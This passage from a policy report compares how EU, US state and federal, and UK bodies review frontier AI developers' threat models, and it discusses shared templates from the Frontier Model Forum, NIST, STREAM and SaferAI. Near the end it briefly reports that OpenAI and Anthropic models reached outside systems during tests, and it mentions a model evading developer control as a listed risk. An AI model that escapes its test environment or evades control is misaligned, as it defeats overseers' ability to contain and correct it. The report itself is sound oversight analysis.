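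If the official is right, the Commission could act on a poor threat model for testing only after the test had gone wrong. The Code is broader, because signatories promise to assess risk throughout development. But signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, so it may be hard to enforce where the Act doesn't apply.

Several civil society groups argue in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. The Commission is building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let officials check a company's test scores, but someone would still have to decide which attackers and harms to test for. The scientific panel that advises the AI Office seems better placed to decide that. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, who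 helped write the safety chapter.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53*, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use third parties to assess risks, and manage the risks of models they use internally.

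All of this describes a process, so the law doesn't require a threat model. It does define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also lists a few broad causes, such as expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. These are closer to risk areas than to scenarios. The company in the hospital case could comply by explaining how it sets its cyber threshold, without mentioning who might attack a hospital.

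When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk, along with the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries about internal use could be valuable because they cover models that the company may never release, and the EU's authority over such models is disputed. But an official who reads only a summary can't easily tell whether the company left out a scenario.

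Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

A company can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers would learn more from such a description than from the bare "[Appendix redacted]" in Anthropic's February report.

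An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to publish a framework, breaking it or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. It can't penalise a company merely for reasoning badly. Companies have some incentive to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to break.

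New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but neither change requires companies to write better scenarios.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, the hospital assessment would pass even though it omits amateurs. Auditors could catch that omission if they also had to judge whether the assessment was adequate, but they would then need specialists in cyberattacks and biology as well as people who know how to check procedures.

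### Government review without a legal duty

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and their safeguards, often before release, but no British law requires companies to give it access. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

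Both bodies are mainly known for testing models, not for ruling on whether a company's threat model is sound. Their tests can still expose a weak one. If a company had overlooked attacks by amateurs, AISI might test whether amateurs could attack a simulated hospital with the model's help, and a high success rate would reveal the gap. This works only if the testers think of amateurs. Neither body can block a release, so the company could still release the model despite the result.

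In 2026 the White House added its own scheme for assessing the cybersecurity risks of new models. According to Semafor, the White House asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Officials discussed the assessment framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but don't plan to publish its details. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the framework would cover only the top products of American developers.

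The scheme has one clear advantage over the EU's, since officials see the AI model a month before the public does. But outsiders can't tell whether companies also hand over their threat models, what attackers officials consider, or what result would worry officials. Critics of the secrecy point out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, thinks the critics misread the situation and suspects that the government has no mature method to hide. He thinks the scheme's real use is to give officials an early look at upcoming AI abilities, including some that could help with cyberattack and defence, and that a government would want to keep this private anyway.

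He has a good point about the results and the test tasks, which developers could train their models to pass if they knew them. But his argument doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret. Telling the public that officials consider both amateurs and hostile states would help neither group. And if the methods are immature, outside criticism is more useful now than it will be once they are settled.

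### Could an official reject a poor scenario?

| Regime | What officials receive | Could they reject the hospital assessment for leaving out amateurs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | An unredacted report, including the results of risk modelling | Probably, but usually after release |
| California | A public framework and summaries | No, unless the company broke its own framework or misled readers |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same | Probably not |
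| Illinois, from 2028 | Annual independent audits as well | It depends on what auditors have to judge |
| AISI and CAISI | Whatever access the company agrees to | No, but they can test the missing scenario themselves |
| White House scheme | The model, 30 days before release | Outsiders can't tell |

Even in the EU, the regulator could probably, but not certainly, reject a company's threat model. The AI Office would have to argue that the company's scenarios weren't "appropriate" or that its risk modelling fell short of the state of the art. The company could reply that it had used its judgement, as the Code allows, or that it complied with the Act in another way. Nobody has publicly tested either argument. The FDA, by contrast, can keep a medical device off the market.

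The main argument for letting officials object to a company's threat scenarios is that every later step of the risk assessment depends on them. An official who can object only to test results has no grounds to do so when a company runs a good test of the wrong scenario. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer scenarios in which their model looks harmless. Officials can know things that no company does. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to attack hospitals, and the AI Office receives unredacted reports from competing developers, so it can notice a scenario that four companies considered and a fifth left out.

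One objection to letting governments block a model over flawed threat scenarios is that there is no agreed standard for a good scenario. Experts disagree about whether scarce expertise is the main barrier to a biological attack, so an official who rejects a company's view may just be taking the other side. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. If a regulator had blocked Claude Opus 4.6 over the flaws that METR found in Anthropic's section on automated research, it would have blocked a model whose risk METR considered very low. Companies might also start writing the scenarios that officials like, so that everyone prepares for the same few dangers. A government could also use such a vague standard to punish a company it disliked.

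The harm from mistaken objections depends largely on whether an objection blocks a release or only requires a reply. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 assessments have a serious gap in their scenarios, and that reviewers catch 70% of these but also wrongly object to 20% of the 90 sound ones. They would raise 7 justified objections and 18 mistaken ones, so 72% of their objections would be wrong. If each objection blocked a release for months, companies would have good reason to fight the whole system. If it only required the company to reply within two weeks, finding seven serious gaps would be well worth 18 unnecessary replies.

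Officials should therefore have the power to send an assessment back with a specific objection, such as "You haven't considered attackers without training". The company would have to test the missing scenario or explain why it doesn't matter. Officials should need stronger grounds to block a release, such as evidence that the missing scenario could lead to severe harm and that the company has no adequate answer. The AI Office could start by using its existing power to request information. It could ask each signatory about scenarios that appear in other companies' reports but not in the signatory's own, without naming those companies.

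## Proposals for shared and standard threat-model documents

An official can compare companies' reports to spot a scenario that one of them left out, but only if the reports describe risks in similar terms. There are three main proposals for making the reports more alike. Companies could fill in a common template, so that every threat model covers the same questions. They could agree on a vocabulary of risks and thresholds, so that "novice" or "significant uplift" means the same thing in every report. Or several companies could adopt a single threat model, so that their reports differ only in how their AI systems perform against it.

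Two developers might both rate the risk of supplier fraud as low. If they used the same template, a reader might discover that one had considered untrained fraudsters and the other only professional gangs. If they used a common vocabulary, the reader would know that both count a doubling of the success rate as "significant". If they shared a threat model, both would test untrained fraudsters against the same mock company, and the reader could compare the two success rates directly.

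### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum is well placed to try all three because its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) build many of the most capable models. On 28 March 2025 it announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

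- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in AI models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into or manipulate AI models, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

None of these is quite a threat model. The "threats" category covers attacks on AI models, whereas most developers' threat models concern harm caused by people using AI or by AI systems themselves. A company could describe a misuse scenario when it warns others about a dangerous capability, but the announcement doesn't mention this. Shared information can still influence threat models indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published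 in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including designing tests, improving safeguards and writing internal safety policies.

Only members take part in the exchange, which the Forum says depends on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear fines, lawsuits or losing ground to a competitor. That is a good reason to start with a small group, but developers outside it, such as xAI and Cohere, miss the warnings, and attackers can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

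Outsiders learn little about what members exchange. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and was still working on this in May. It also reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but didn't describe any. The Forum could safely say how many exchanges had led a member to change a test or a threat model, though nobody should publish a collection of working jailbreaks.

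### How far members agree

The Frontier Model Forum's published reports come closer to a shared vocabulary. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) described an emerging consensus on three risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covered at least two of them.

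Members agreed less on the details. They had no standard figure for how bad a harm must be. The Forum gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an example of large-scale economic damage, while OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at hundreds of billions. Members also measured uplift against different baselines. In its initial risk assessments, before considering safeguards, Anthropic compared its models with what was available in 2023. Microsoft compared its models with current tools, including AI models that anyone can download.

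The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's measured uplift. Suppose beginners succeed at an attack 2% of the time with the tools of 2023, 6% of the time with today's AI models and 7% of the time with a new one. The new model makes success 3.5 times as likely as it was with the 2023 tools, but only about 1.2 times as likely as it is with today's models. Two companies could honestly publish these two figures for identical models, and if both called their figure "uplift" without stating the baseline, a reader would think that one model was far more dangerous.

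The Forum called for harmonised practice on baselines but did not settle what that practice should be. One approach it mentioned was for developers to promise standards at least as strict as the rest of the industry's, and to share enough about their safeguards for others to compare them. This would discourage any one company from falling behind, but it wouldn't stop all of them from relaxing their standards together.

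The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) identifies two thresholds on which Forum members are converging: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that can carry out a whole attack without human help. The report also includes each member's wording as of January 2026, so readers can check how closely the members agree.

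The table shows how each member's wording applies to a hypothetical model that can break into a reasonably well-defended company by itself, from start to finish, but only through publicly known software flaws.

| Member | Threshold, abridged | Does the imagined model reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Yes |
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person discover new, valuable vulnerabilities and automate their use | No, because it finds nothing new |
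| Meta (Cyber 1) | Automates the compromise of a corporate network with best-practice security, such as full patching | Probably not, because public flaws usually have patches |
| Microsoft (High) | Gives "meaningful uplift" to less skilled people in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Depends on "meaningful" and on the damage |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Depends on an estimate of the harm |
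| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates "sophisticated destructive" attacks | Depends on whether the break-in counts as destructive |

The six companies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model even though they appear to agree. Meta and Anthropic have since replaced their frameworks, so the answers for them may have changed. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed meaning and that this makes comparison harder. It also finds little agreement on what counts as best-practice security. Agreeing on those two definitions would help readers more than further agreement on which risk areas matter.

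Members also use different tests. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited in reports on their models, and only two of them appear in more than one company's reports. The list isn't complete, but it suggests that readers can rarely compare scores across companies. The Forum firmly recommends that developers write detailed scenarios, but it advises them only to "consider" mapping threat models to tests.

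These reports describe the members' thresholds and a general method, but not the scenarios behind them. Some members, such as Meta, publish their own scenarios, but the Forum's reporting tiers for biological tests reserve fully specified threat models for trusted readers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the six companies have similar attacks in mind.

### Public templates from NIST and STREAM

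The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took the template approach in its draft guidance AI 800-1, which covers the misuse of powerful AI models. The draft recommends that developers keep a list of "threat profiles" describing who might misuse a model and how. Such a list would let a reader check whether a developer had considered both amateurs and experts. But the guidance is voluntary, and two developers could follow it and still list different attackers.

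*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) offers a more detailed template for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts, some at AI companies.

Three of the criteria concern the link between a test and a harm. For full credit on the threat model, a report must state the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI abilities that would help. It must also explain why the test is a good measure of those abilities and note any major limitations. In the team's sample answer, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and no education beyond an undergraduate science degree, and their main obstacle is specialised laboratory technique. The developer therefore tests how well the model troubleshoots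 laboratory problems.

Another criterion requires the developer to explain what the score means. In the sample, science undergraduates score 60%. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence of this ability, so the developer has to test further. The developer must also state whether it set the 60% threshold before running the test. Meta's readers couldn't establish this for the Muse Spark thresholds.

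STREAM makes it much easier to follow the chain from a threat model to a test, but it doesn't require reports to list the steps of the attack in order, the defences or the scenarios left out. Adding up the scores could also hide a serious omission. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing, and around 20 apply to each test, so a report with no threat model would lose only about 5% of the total on that criterion.

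McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses how a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer can meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test, as long as the report gives readers enough detail to notice the problem. The team therefore warns against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

It is hard to say how widely developers have adopted STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three company reports with STREAM's criteria, but all three came out before the standard, so they provide only a baseline for measuring later progress.

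### SaferAI's cyber models

Even with a template, every company writes its own scenarios. SaferAI's nine cyber risk models, published in December 2025, are detailed enough for several companies to share. The model that Murray and colleagues document most fully concerns gangs of about ten people who steal and encrypt the data of small and medium-sized companies, then demand a ransom.

The team splits each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that lists 14 goals attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The team includes a goal as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. As in the fraud example, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the probability of the whole attack. If a step can be completed in any of several ways and the attacker can try them all, the step is more likely to succeed. For example, two independent methods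 that each work half the time give a 75% chance of success.

The team first estimates the harm without AI, using surveys, official data and past cases. For the ransomware model, it assumes 10 gangs that each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Because the figures are public, anyone can check them against other evidence, which wouldn't be possible with a rating of "moderate". Murray and colleagues did this and found that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they considered plausible.

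Experts then estimate how each number would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve a hacking exercise of a given difficulty. The exercises come from Cybench, which Meta also used for Muse Spark, and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. For the ransomware model, nine experts made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop, and then revised them. The model has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

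To combine the estimates, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of possible totals, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who expects AI to help with one part of an attack will often expect it to help with others. Suppose one expert predicts 100 attacks with a 2% success rate and another predicts 300 with a 10% rate. They expect 2 and 30 successful attacks, an average of 16. If the team averaged the two quantities separately before multiplying, it would get 200 × 6% = 12 and understate the risk.

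With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm increased most for phishing by amateurs. It fell in two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's answers suggested that AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down these attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall may come from the method.

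For ransomware against smaller companies, Claude's estimates gave a 90% range from about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Claude's probabilities were close to theirs, so most of the disagreement came from quantities such as the number of attackers. More research on those quantities would therefore be especially useful.

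Three features would have to change before developers could use these models to compare their products:

- **Safeguards.** The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. A company with excellent safeguards would get the same result as a company with none. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and a comparison between developers would need it.
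- **Relevant tests.** Phishing had the largest increase, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The estimates for phishing therefore depend on a loose connection between hacking puzzles and persuasive emails.
- **Harder tests.** Muse Spark 1.1 has since come close to the maximum score on Cybench, so a threat model based on that score may soon be unable to tell developers' products apart.

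### Pooling expertise without pooling mistakes

The best argument for sharing threat models is that there are too few experts for every company to do this work separately. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to find nine who would take part. At that rate, the Forum's six members would have to send 258 invitations in total if each wanted its own group of nine for a single scenario. Separate panels would be even harder to fill in biology, where Anthropic describes a shortage of specialists.

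*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that uncoordinated efforts may duplicate work and cause confusion about which practices apply where. Jackson and colleagues report that Touzet and colleagues see fragmentation as the main obstacle to progress in AI risk modelling. Incentives are also a problem. The Forum reports that, under Google's framework, the company's adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, because these protections do much less good if only one company has them. A common standard could reassure each company that its competitors will bear the same burden.

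The most serious objection is that a shared threat model could lead every developer to overlook the same threats. The Forum notes that members' cyber frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may be able to do the most damage. If members turned their current consensus into a standard, they might all leave out such attackers.

Developers can share blind spots even when they write their threat models separately. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own, but AI models from both companies reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic found its cases only because of OpenAI's.

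Companies developing a shared threat model should each draft their own list of scenarios before combining them. Suppose each of six companies has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular danger, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one company writes the threat model and the others copy it, there is a 30% chance that all six miss the danger. If they combine six lists written separately, the chance falls to 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because the companies' mistakes will overlap. Outsiders should also contribute lists, because the companies have similar staff and commercial interests.

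Members drafting a shared document might also settle on the weakest version that all of them will accept. The Forum's cyber table includes only thresholds on which there is consensus, and its advice on traceability is mild. A standard could instead start from the best provisions that SaferAI found in companies' existing frameworks, and require any company that rejects one to explain why. The standard should also be a minimum, so that a company with a better scenario has no reason to remove that scenario.

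Competition law is another concern, because rivals who coordinate their decisions may be restricting competition. The Forum's members spent about a year working with lawyers on the scope of their agreement, and the Forum says its system ensures compliance with antitrust law. The risk probably depends on what the companies agree to. An agreement to delay releases at the same threshold could directly affect what customers can buy. Companies can share templates and scenarios without agreeing to such delays, and a common description of an attacker has little to do with prices or products.

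A file containing several companies' most dangerous scenarios would be more valuable to a thief than any one company's. To avoid putting all their secrets in one place, developers could share the basic elements of each scenario widely and keep the hazardous technical details in separate files. McCaslin and colleagues propose a suitable check for public reports, in which the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had seen the omitted details.
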